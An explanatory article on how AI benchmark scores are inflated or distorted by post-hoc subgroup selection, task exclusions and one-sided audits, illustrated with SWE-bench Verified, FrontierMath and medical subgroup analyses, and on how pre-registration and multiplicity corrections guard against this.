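Each group of tasks within a benchmark has its own score, so a developer who runs the benchmark only once can still look at all of these scores and then make a claim about the groups where the model scored well.

### Twenty categories and a coin toss

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 tasks, ten in each of 20 categories, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. Any difference between its category scores is then due to luck.

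Ten such tasks have 1,024 equally likely combinations of success and failure. Of these, 45 have exactly eight successes, 10 have nine and one has ten. The chance of eight or more successes in a given category is therefore 56/1,024, or 5.5 per cent. The chance that all 20 categories have fewer than eight successes is 0.945 to the twentieth power, about 32 per cent. In the other 68 per cent of cases, at least one category has a score of 80 per cent or higher, and the developer could announce that the model is strong in that category, such as tax law.

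The developer can make a broader claim by pooling the five best categories. On average, the model solves 34.5 of those 50 tasks, for a reported score of 69 per cent. Its usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 82 and excludes the true value of 50. The five worst categories average 31 per cent, which would suit a developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

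### Merging categories and moving cut-offs

So far the categories have been fixed, but in practice the developer can often change them. It could merge tax law and bookkeeping into "finance", and few readers would object. If the developer sorts the 20 categories into ten pairs before the test, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one pair reaches 14 successes out of 20. If it can merge any two categories after seeing the results, the chance is 91 per cent, because the two best categories only need 14 successes between them.

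Moving a difficulty cut-off has a similar effect. Suppose the ten tasks in each category are ordered from easiest to hardest, and the developer may drop up to five of the hardest on the grounds that ordinary users never need them. A category then counts as a success if the model solved at least 80 per cent of the first five tasks, or of the first six, and so on up to ten. If the model still has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task, the chance of success in a category rises from 5.5 to 19.7 per cent. Across 20 categories, the chance of at least one success rises from 68 to 99 per cent.

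Real benchmarks already include such cut-offs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives difficulty labels from human annotators, with 196 of the 500 programming tasks labeled easy and 45 labeled hard. A developer could make a claim about the 196 easy tasks, the 455 that are not hard, or all 500, and any of these choices would seem natural.

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher finds a pattern in the data and then presents it as the hypothesis the study set out to test. The data cannot test that hypothesis, because the researcher would have proposed a different one if the data had come out differently.

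HARKing can be unintentional, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out. They called the general problem the "garden of forking paths". A developer may look at the results once, see one sensible way to group the tasks, and calculate one score without trying any other grouping. The score is still biased if different results would have made another grouping look sensible, even though the developer may believe that it made no choice. The bias is hard to correct afterwards because nobody can count the groupings that the developer would have used if the results had been different.

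### Tasks that could not run

Evaluators also leave tasks out for reasons unrelated to the results. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) left out the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would not run on its infrastructure. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes the other 477 as a fixed subset that OpenAI used for all its runs of the benchmark. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* also reports 23 exclusions and explains that the solutions to those problems "did not reliably pass". OpenAI therefore seems to have checked whether the benchmark's own solutions worked, which doesn't depend on how well its models did.

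Even so, the missing tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Readers can work out how much this could matter by counting all the missing tasks first as failed and then as solved. The system card gives a score of 71 per cent, or about 339 of 477 tasks, for a version of o3 that OpenAI trained to answer even unsafe requests. With the 23 missing tasks included, its score would be about 68 per cent (339/500) if it had failed them all and about 72 per cent (362/500) if it had solved them all.

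| Model | Score on 477 tasks | All 23 failed | All 23 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, test version | 71.0% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

OpenAI itself published the lower figure for GPT-4.1 and called it conservative. The lower figure is the cautious choice for a release page, but the o3 score comes from the part of the system card that assesses whether the model could help to improve AI systems dangerously. There, the cautious figure is the upper one, 72.3 per cent.

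The two bounds are always 4.6 points apart, because the 23 omitted tasks are 4.6 per cent of 500. They must contain the score the model would have got on all 500 tasks in the same run. They don't account for sampling error, which a confidence interval would include and which would add about four points on each side. If a rival scored 70 per cent on all 500 tasks, o3's 71 per cent would not show that it was ahead, because its score on all 500 could be below 70.

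Such comparisons do arise, because developers leave out different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks and later models on all 500, while Epoch AI runs 484. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of those 16. Its evidence suggests that the real effect is much smaller. Systems on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and dropping all 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score only from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

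Bounds are most useful when the exclusions are large or suspicious. In November's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, Fable's bounds were 7.4 points apart because nine tasks were missing from its score. If the developer of Heron, the invented office model, drops the 80 contract tasks and reports 79 per cent on the other 320, the bounds are 63.5 and 83.5 per cent. Readers can calculate these bounds without knowing why the contract tasks are missing, as long as the developer states how many tasks it left out.

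### Removing faulty tasks

An evaluator can't trust the mark on a faulty task, because the test may reject correct work or accept incomplete work. Removing faulty tasks should make the score more accurate, but that depends on where the evaluator looks for them.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The evaluator checks the 40 failures, finds eight with faulty tests and removes them, which raises the score to 60 out of 92, or 65.2 per cent. If faults are just as common among the solved tasks, 12 of those 60 also have faulty tests. Removing all 20 faulty tasks leaves 48 successes out of 80, or 60 per cent, so the 5.2-point gain came entirely from checking only the failures.

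The table compares this case with two others. In each case, 20 of the 100 tasks are faulty and the original score is 60 per cent.

| Where the faults are | Faulty tasks among the 60 solved | Faulty tasks among the 40 failed | Score after auditing failures only | Score after auditing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 12 | 8 | 65.2% | 60% |
| Mostly strict tests | 4 | 16 | 71.4% | 70% |
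| Mostly weak tests | 16 | 4 | 62.5% | 55% |

An audit of failures can never lower a score, because it reduces the number of tasks but not the number of successes. Repairing the tests instead of removing them can't lower it either, because a repaired test can turn a failure into a success, but nobody checks the solved tasks for weak tests. In the middle row, where strict tests cause most of the faults, a score of 60 is too low and the one-sided audit does little harm. The evaluator has to check some of the solved tasks too to find out which row applies.

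Auditing every task with equal care removes the bias. If that takes too much work, the evaluator can audit a random sample. A sample of 25 tasks would contain about 15 that the model solved and ten that it failed. If faults are equally common in both groups, about three of the 15 and two of the ten would be faulty. The model would then score about 12 out of 20 on the sound tasks, or 60 per cent. With so few tasks, this estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

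One-sided audits can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model also solved 60 of the 100 tasks, including four of the eight faulty ones that the first model failed. After the evaluator removes those eight, the first model scores 65.2 per cent (60 of 92) and the second scores 60.9 per cent (56 of 92). This gap arises because the evaluator chose which tasks to check by looking only at the first model's failures.

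### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a fault in real software and has to fix it without seeing the tests that will check its work. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark. It picked the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

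The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks o3 had trouble with. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows that at least 82 of 500 tasks (16.4 per cent) are faulty, which is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent Epoch AI estimated earlier. OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit, so it could not say how many of them have tests that are too weak.

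OpenAI retired the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same. If it had instead deleted the 82 tasks and recalculated its scores, the gain could have been large. A model that had solved 400 of the 500 tasks and none of the 82 would have gone from 80 to 95.7 per cent. An audit of failures was a reasonable basis for retiring the benchmark, because overly strict tests show up as failures, and 82 of them are enough to show that the remaining gap below 100 per cent is a poor measure of the models' ability.

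OpenAI also had evidence that some successes were suspect. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models from different developers about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. An audit of failures would miss every task that a model passed because it had seen the answer.

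Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in September 2026, with two other models above 96. If the 97 per cent covers all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged faulty. The score alone doesn't show why it passed so many of them. The reviewers may have been too harsh, or newer models may have become good at guessing what hidden tests require. Those models may also have learned the answers in training, which OpenAI's experiments make plausible.

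When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. It later audited that benchmark too, with a better design. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers had to form their own view of each task before seeing a model's attempt, so a model's failure was less likely to sway them.

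This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent. Some of the audit's corrections would therefore lower scores. However, only flagged tasks received the closer review. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would help to show how many faults the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, but again published no corrected scores.

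### The revision of FrontierMath

Epoch AI rescored FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow after a human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June, leaving 338.

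Epoch AI did not explain in either notice whether it had checked every problem or how it had picked the ones to review. It changed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent, and presents that figure as the error rate for the whole benchmark. This suggests that it checked every problem but does not prove it. If it checked only some, such as those that strong models failed, 42 per cent would be a minimum.

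For this benchmark, the method of selection probably matters less than for a programming test. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects that a model has almost no chance of guessing. A wrong answer key will therefore fail a model that answers correctly, and will rarely pass one that answers incorrectly. Most of the faulty problems should then be ones the model failed, as in the middle row of the table above, so even a full audit would raise scores. The main exception would be a mistake so natural that the problem's author and the model both make it.

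Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose across the board after the revision while the ranking of models stayed similar. It gives GPT-5.5 about 35.4 per cent on Tier 4 before the revision and 72.5 per cent after it, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. This is plausible, though the corrections can't quite explain all of it. A score of 35.4 per cent would be 17 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept private. Removing seven failed problems would raise it to 17 out of 41, or 41 per cent. Even if all 12 corrected problems had turned from failures into successes, the score would only be 29 out of 41, or 71 per cent. Chance or a difference in set-up must account for the rest, and the article warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable.

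FrontierMath also shows a limit of random samples. Early on, Epoch AI had experts review a random selection of problems again, and they found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites a similar estimate of 7 per cent from the original release. The later review found six to eight times as many. A random sample stops the evaluator from favouring failures, but the estimate will still be too low if the reviewers miss errors in the sample.

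### Good uses of a second look

Studying results after a test is still useful, because developers learn most about a model's weaknesses by reading its failures. Heron solved only 26 of 80 contract tasks, and its developer should find out why. If the model loses track of defined terms in long documents, for example, the developer can try to fix that. Finding and fixing such a problem doesn't require an unbiased score.

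A pattern found in the results can also become a hypothesis for a new test. Suppose the coin-tossing model solved eight of ten tax law tasks, and its developer suspects a real strength. If the developer writes ten new tax law tasks and names them as the test beforehand, the chance that the model solves eight or more by luck is only 5.5 per cent. With 40 new tasks, the chance of scoring 80 per cent or more by luck is about one in 11,000. The developer has to leave the original ten tasks out of the new score. If they are added to the 40 new ones, the eight lucky answers raise the expected score from 50 to 56 per cent.

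AI systems have recently solved several open problems in mathematics, which is good evidence that they can sometimes do so. But people hear about these problems because they were solved, so a list of them can't show how often the systems fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tests models on a fixed list of 68 unsolved problems posed or collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and every model got the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five models tested, solved two of the 68 (3 per cent).

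By late October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI lists every solution and marks those from its official runs, in which each model gets one attempt at each problem. Solutions found any other way do not raise a model's score.

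## What defining subgroups before testing prevents

Because *FrontierMath Erdős* has a fixed list of problems, nobody can improve a model's score by dropping the ones it failed. A developer can protect subgroup scores in a similar way by assigning every item to exactly one group and publishing the assignments before the test. The developer then can't redraw the groups to suit the results, for example by merging tax law with bookkeeping because the model did well on both, or by moving a difficulty cut-off to just below the tasks it failed. Readers also know how many groups there are, which they need to know to correct for multiple comparisons.

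### A stricter threshold for each group

The model in the earlier example had a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 200 tasks, ten in each of 20 categories. Without a correction, it had a 68 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 per cent in at least one category. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false finding by the number of tests, so a developer who accepts a 5 per cent chance overall allows 0.25 per cent for each category. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall chance stays within 5 per cent even if the categories are related.

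A model that guesses solves all ten tasks in a category 0.1 per cent of the time and nine or more 1.1 per cent of the time, so only a perfect score passes. This makes false findings rare, but a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent in a category will get a perfect score only 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The developer would miss about nine in ten real strengths of that size.

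Fewer and larger groups help a great deal:

| Partition | Threshold per group | Successes needed | Chance of any false finding | Chance that a group with a true rate of 80% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 10 | 0.25% | 10 | 2% | 11% |
| 10 groups of 20 | 0.5% | 17 | 1% | 41% |
| 4 groups of 50 | 1.25% | 34 | 3% | 99% |

The last column assumes the strength extends to the whole group. Suppose the model has a true success rate of 80 per cent on tax law alone, and the developer has grouped those ten tasks with 40 others on which the model is still guessing. The model will then reach 34 successes in the group only about 5 per cent of the time. Large groups are therefore useful only if their tasks test the same ability.

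Holm's method refines Bonferroni's, finding at least as much while keeping the same 5 per cent limit. The evaluator calculates each group's p-value, the probability of scoring at least that high by chance, and starts with the smallest. Suppose the four groups of 50 have 36, 33, 27 and 24 successes. Under Bonferroni, only the group with 36 passes. Under Holm, that group has to meet the same threshold of 1.25 per cent, but once it has passed, only three groups remain and the threshold rises to a third of 5 per cent, or 1.67 per cent. The chance of 33 or more successes is 1.64 per cent, so that group passes too. The group with 27 fails at the next threshold, and the evaluator stops there. Holm's method doesn't solve the problem for groups of ten, because nine out of ten would pass only after 16 other categories had perfect scores.

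A developer who hasn't fixed the groups before testing could in principle correct for every grouping it might have chosen. But 20 categories can form 1,048,575 different sets, so the significance threshold for each would be about one in 21 million. A set of five categories would then need 44 successes out of 50 instead of 34, and a set with a true success rate of 80 per cent would reach 44 only 10 per cent of the time. This correction doesn't cover movable cut-offs. Fixing the groups before testing prevents false findings of strength and also makes real strengths much easier to detect.

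### Picking out one group

Fixing the groups in advance doesn't stop a developer from putting the highest-scoring one in the headline. If the model is guessing, the best of 20 categories of ten averages 79 per cent, and the best of four groups of 50 averages 57. Requiring the group to pass a corrected threshold makes false claims rarer but can exaggerate true ones. A category of ten with a true rate of 80 per cent, for example, passes only if it scores 100.

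The best-known demonstration comes from medicine. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, tested aspirin in more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* recounts that the editors of the Lancet wanted a table of results by type of patient. The researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by star sign. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the deaths in the first month:

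| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 | 1,016 of 8,600 |

Aspirin reduced deaths in the trial by 23 per cent overall. The trial's report, quoted in SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, gives a 9 per cent increase in deaths for Libra and Gemini and a 28 per cent reduction for everyone else.

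The researchers thought of dividing the patients by star sign only after the trial, but they could not have adjusted the boundaries to fit the results, because the patients' birthdays had already fixed them. A protocol that listed all twelve signs in advance would have led to the same twelve results. The error comes from looking at all twelve, picking the two least promising and pooling them. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. If aspirin works equally well for every sign, there is a better than even chance that at least one sign will show no benefit, and roughly a one in five chance that at least two will.

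Taken alone, the difference between Libra and Gemini combined and the other ten signs has a p-value of about 0.002, which most readers would find convincing. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.0008, and the difference would not have been significant.

Less absurd subgroups have misled doctors for years. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes that seemed to show no benefit for women. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women, yet US regulators approved the treatment only for men until 1998.

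Even a subgroup named in the protocol can mislead. *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations* (Austin, Mamdani and colleagues, 2006) cites PRAISE, a trial of the drug amlodipine for heart failure. The trial found no benefit overall, but amlodipine seemed to prevent deaths (p < 0.001) in a prespecified subgroup of patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries. A second trial designed to test this result found no effect. Peto would give some weight to a single prespecified subgroup if the protocol also predicted the direction of the difference, but he warns that protocols with several subgroups can still produce seriously wrong answers.

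Peto's usual advice is to apply the overall result to every subgroup and give little weight to the differences. Evaluators of AI models can follow this only in part, because a model can be good at one subject and poor at another, whereas aspirin probably works in much the same way for most patients. Heron, the invented office model, solved 85 per cent of spreadsheet tasks and 32.5 per cent of contract tasks. That gap is far too large to be luck, so its overall score of 70 per cent would be a bad prediction for either. When groups are small and differ only slightly, though, the overall score is often a better guide than each group's own score.

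### Other ways around a fixed partition

A developer can register 20 categories, publish the four best and correct for only four tests. This raises the significance threshold for each test from 0.25 to 1.25 per cent, so nine successes out of ten are enough to pass. A model that is guessing has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least nine in one or more of the 20 categories, but only a 2 per cent chance of getting all ten. The correction therefore has to cover every comparison the developer could have reported. The software library by Chandrahas compares all pairs of models, within each subset of a benchmark if necessary, and corrects for all of them. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) shows only the seven comparisons with the base model in its main table but similarly corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems, so the number of tests doesn't depend on which systems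 did best.

Researchers can also disagree about which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for flattery in language models, applies Holm's method to three groupings of its tests. One of its two main results is significant when the correction covers only the main hypotheses, but not when it covers every comparison in the paper, including routine checks. The paper makes a reasonable case for the narrower grouping and discloses the choice. But a developer who could choose the grouping after seeing the p-values could pick one that gave the answer it wanted, so the plan has to specify the grouping too.

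A developer can also choose subgroups using an older model's results. Suppose a previous model solved half of a benchmark's 200 tasks, but 69 per cent of the 50 tasks in its five best categories. The developer registers those 50 tasks as a group called "core skills" and then tests a new model on the same benchmark. If the new model gives the same result as the old one on 80 per cent of tasks, it will average 61 per cent on core skills while still solving half of the whole benchmark. The developer registered the group before the new test, but used the earlier model to find out which items are easy for models of this kind. Choosing the group from pilot runs on the test items has the same effect, and is worse because those runs involve the new model itself.

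Using separate items for the pilot and the test solves the pilot problem. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), four pre-registered studies of a language model, confined its pilot to 700 items and froze its first plan on 30 September 2026, before any of the test items were run. Evaluators can also form the groups without using any outcomes. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, grouped patients by characteristics that existed before treatment, fixed the groups and then evaluated treatment policies on other patients. The policy that appeared best varied between experiments, and no difference between policies remained significant after Holm's correction. On a benchmark, an evaluator could group the tasks by subject or length, though familiarity with earlier models might still influence the choice of features.

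If a subgroup is defined vaguely, a developer can change which tasks it contains after testing without appearing to change the definition. Suppose a plan has a group of 50 "complex" tasks, ten of which could just as well count as routine, and ten tasks outside the group could just as well count as complex. If the model is guessing and gets about half the tasks right, it will solve about ten of these 20 borderline tasks. By putting those ten in the group and leaving the failures out, the developer raises the group's score from about 50 to 60 per cent without changing its size. Listing the item numbers in each group before testing, rather than only describing the group, would prevent this.

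Finally, the developer can change the plan. Some changes are harmless or necessary, for example when a task won't run, and a log lets readers judge them. Without a log, readers can't tell a revised plan from the original.

### What a trustworthy plan needs

These gaps can be closed only if the plan and the report meet several conditions together.

| Condition | What it prevents | Can outsiders check it? |
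|---|---|---|
| The plan lists the items in each group and covers the whole benchmark | Dropping items or redrawing vague boundaries | Yes, with access to the list |
| The report gives the result for every group | Publishing only the strong groups | Yes, by comparing it with the plan |
| The plan states which score will be the headline and how to calculate it | Choosing the best group or measure afterwards | Yes |
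| An independent party records when it received the plan | Writing the plan after the official test | Partly |
| The report lists every departure from the plan | Silent changes | Partly |

The rule for choosing the headline result should cover the measure as well as the group. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) analysed a chest X-ray model and found a significant gap between racial groups in how often it wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy. They found no significant gap in how well its scores separated healthy patients from ill ones, which is another standard measure. A developer could therefore truthfully report either a gap or no gap for the same model and groups, depending on the measure chosen.

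A time stamp can show that a plan existed on a certain day, but not that the developer hadn't already run the test in private. The developer might also have deposited several plans in different places and mentioned only the one that worked. Outsiders can't tell whether a log of changes is complete either, since they see only the changes that leave a trace in the published documents.

For *Before the Word* (2026), a study of small language models, the researchers froze the plan, scripts and item files on 12 November 2026. They recorded a SHA-256 hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does, and they list their deviations from the plan in a table. The hashes can reveal later changes to the files, but the researchers describe the plan as an internal document with no entry in an outside registry, so readers have to trust them about when the hashes were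 recorded. Depositing the hashes with an independent registry that day would have confirmed the date without revealing the items, so developers of secret benchmarks could do the same.

Private test runs are harder to rule out. An outside evaluator can prevent them by keeping the items secret until the developer has submitted both its model and its plan. Otherwise, the partition protects readers only from choices made after the time stamp.

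A plan could meet every condition in the table and still hide a weakness. Suppose Heron's developer knows that the model does badly on contracts and registers two groups, "business files" (spreadsheets and contracts) and "letters". Heron solved 196 of 280 business files and 84 of 120 letters, so both groups score exactly 70 per cent. The groups cover every task and the developer publishes all the results, but readers cannot tell that Heron fails two contracts in three. The benchmark's author or an independent evaluator should therefore choose the groups, or at least publish a finer set of categories that the developer has to use.

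### Confirming a finding on other items

A developer who doesn't want to commit to groups in advance can look for patterns in one half of the items and test them on the other half. Austin and colleagues tried this with star signs, randomly splitting the records of 10.7 million Ontario residents into two halves. In the first half, they searched 223 common diagnoses until they had found two for each sign that people born under it were significantly more likely to be hospitalized for. Only two of these 24 associations were also significant in the second half. Leos had more bleeding in the digestive tract, and Sagittarians broke their upper arms more often.

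Testing on the second half of the data eliminated 22 false findings, but the two that remained were probably due to chance too. With 24 tests of false hypotheses, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one will appear significant. When the researchers corrected for the 24 tests, neither association remained significant. Confirmation on new data therefore still needs a multiplicity correction, although for far fewer tests than the 14,718 comparisons implicit in the original search.

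Splitting also uses up items, which are scarce in most AI benchmarks. With ten tasks per category, each half has five. To confirm a category chosen in the first half, the model would have to get all five tasks right in the second, and with a true success rate of 80 per cent it would do so a third of the time. If the developer carried two categories forward, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent and no result could meet it, because five out of five happens by chance 3.1 per cent of the time. With four groups of 50 tasks, a developer could choose one group using the first 25 tasks in each and confirm it on the other 25. Confirmation would require at least 18 successes, which a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would achieve 89 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a group fixed in advance.

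In return, the developer can search the first half freely, but the second half protects only claims chosen beforehand. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that the bias can survive an independent test sample if researchers chose the claim from many candidates, and that rare groups may disappear from one of the halves. *What Does a Harness Repair?* combines a fixed plan with a separate replication set and labels each verdict replicated, not replicated or inconclusive. The inconclusive label is useful because small samples often can't show whether a result replicates.

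### Comparing each group with the rest

Sutariya and Petersen's software tests each group against its complement, the items that differ from it in every feature that defines the group. When the groups partition the items, the complement is all the other groups. With 20 categories, this takes 20 tests, while comparing every pair would take 190, so the correction for multiple testing is less severe.

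Testing each group against its complement also prevents a common mistake. If one category passes a threshold with ten out of ten and another fails with nine, readers may conclude that the model is better at the first, but a direct test would find no evidence of that. The method doesn't help if the developer chose the groups after seeing the results, which Sutariya and Petersen call HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

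### Publishing the result for every item

If developers published the mark for each item along with its subject, length and other features, readers could make their own groups. Sutariya and Petersen's software needs only the model's answers, the correct answers and these features, so an outsider can run it without access to the model. Publishing item-level data would be the best remedy for a partition like Heron's business files, since anyone could separate the contracts again. Readers could also make paired comparisons and calculate clustered standard errors, which they can't do from an average.

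Readers can misuse the freedom to regroup items as easily as developers can. If a model is guessing, its lowest score across 20 categories averages 21 per cent, so a critic who regroups the items will nearly always find something that looks like a serious weakness. Item-level results also come only from the runs that the developer chose to publish. Benchmark maintainers can't release secret questions, but they could publish the marks and category labels.

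A registered partition works well with item-level results, because the developer couldn't adjust the registered claim to fit the results, and others can use the item-level results to find patterns that the partition misses. Split samples suit an evaluator who has many items but little idea where to look.

### How medicine judges subgroup claims

Most subgroup claims are never tested in a second trial, so doctors need to decide which ones to believe. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues drew up a checklist for this, called ICEMAN, in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). They collected 36 possible criteria from the literature, had a panel of experts narrow them down and tested drafts on 17 users. The version for trials has five questions, each with four possible answers. The table gives the extreme answers to each question, with details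 from their manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*.

| Question | Most credible | Least credible |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in an earlier protocol | No, or they formed the idea afterwards |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Strong evidence from a similar trial | Earlier evidence points the other way |
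| Could chance explain the difference between subgroups? | p-value of 0.005 or less | p-value above 0.05 |
| Did they test few dividing features, or allow for the number? | Three or fewer, or a correction, with a protocol | More than about ten, with no correction |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They used the full scale | They picked the cut-off that fitted best |

The user then rates the claim's credibility from very low to high. Two of the worst possible answers usually limit the rating to low, however good the other answers are. The manual gives the star-sign result the worst possible answer on the first question. Its example of a bad cut-off comes from a breast cancer trial in which researchers searched for the value that produced the greatest difference between patients.

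A very small p-value isn't enough for a high credibility rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid for injured patients, the drug reduced deaths from bleeding if doctors gave it within three hours but seemed to increase them after that. The researchers had set the time bands in a published protocol, and the p-value for the difference was below 0.0001. The manual still rates the claim as only moderately credible, partly because the protocol did not state which patients would benefit more and there was little earlier evidence.

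ICEMAN would suit many claims about AI models. If a developer noticed only after testing that its model is good at tax law, that claim would do badly on most of ICEMAN's questions. But an evaluator would have to adapt the fourth question, which counts the features used to divide patients rather than the resulting groups. Star sign counts as one feature although it creates twelve groups, and a benchmark's subject label might create 20 and still count as one.

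The checklist also depends on good records. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020), a plan for a survey of cancer trials, explains that three of the five questions, and possibly a fourth, are best assessed with a study protocol. The plan treats poor reporting as a reason for lower credibility. That rule is sensible for benchmarks too, because a developer then gains nothing by not reporting how many groups it tried. ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary, as its creators admit, and nobody knows how well its ratings predict which subgroup claims are true, because researchers so rarely try to replicate those claims.

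### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed groups is that they can reveal only the failures their author thought of. For example, Heron might lose track of defined terms in any document longer than 30 pages. If those documents were spread across all three of its groups, none of the registered scores would point to the cause. Sutariya and Petersen recommend detailed subgroup analysis because a model may fail on, for example, one type of scanner while its average looks fine.

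This is a good argument for exploring the results, but it doesn't conflict with a registered plan, which limits only what the developer can present as confirmed. The review *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* asks medical researchers to separate exploratory findings from confirmed ones in their reports. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how well AI models edit text in images, does this. It has 19 task subtypes, several with 21 cases or fewer, and treats their ranking as exploratory. It bases its firmer claims on five larger categories with at least 56 cases each.

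Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should take exploratory findings more seriously than this division suggests. Correcting for the number of categories tested reduces false claims of strength, but these evaluators worry more about missing a real one. In a test with ten tasks in each of 20 categories of cyber attack, a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent in one category will fail the corrected threshold there about 89 per cent of the time. Eight successes out of ten would be weak evidence for announcing that the model is skilled in that category, but a good reason to write 40 new tasks of that kind and test it again before release.

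## Whether pre-registration has worked in practice

Researchers in medicine and psychology have been registering their plans for years. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists began registering studies later, after the replication crisis in their field. When a large team repeated a set of published psychology studies, 36 per cent of the repetitions found significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals, and the effects were about half as large (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). A similar project in cancer research tried to repeat 193 experiments and managed to repeat 50. The effects in those 50 were on average 85 per cent smaller than in the originals (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025, *Reproducibility*).

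These projects are good evidence that published results were too favourable. Whether registration cures the problem is harder to establish.

### The record in medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence for pre-registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), who compared large, publicly funded heart trials from before and after registration became mandatory. Trials that found a benefit were common in the earlier period and rare in the later one. This is what we would expect if registration had stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But other changes over the same decades could also help explain the drop. For example, standard treatment improved, which left new drugs less room to do better.

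Two other projects compared trials' plans with their published reports. The COMPare project checked new papers in leading medical journals against the trials' registered outcomes, and found that most had dropped some of these outcomes or added others without saying so. Kasenda and colleagues (2014) did the same for subgroup analyses, using protocols submitted to ethics committees. Many papers that claimed a subgroup effect had no matching analysis in the protocol, and some described an analysis as planned when the protocol did not mention it.

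Both projects are direct evidence that researchers often depart from their plans and that journals often let them. Neither project shows how researchers would have reported these trials without a plan. The plans were still useful, because without them nobody could have found the departures.

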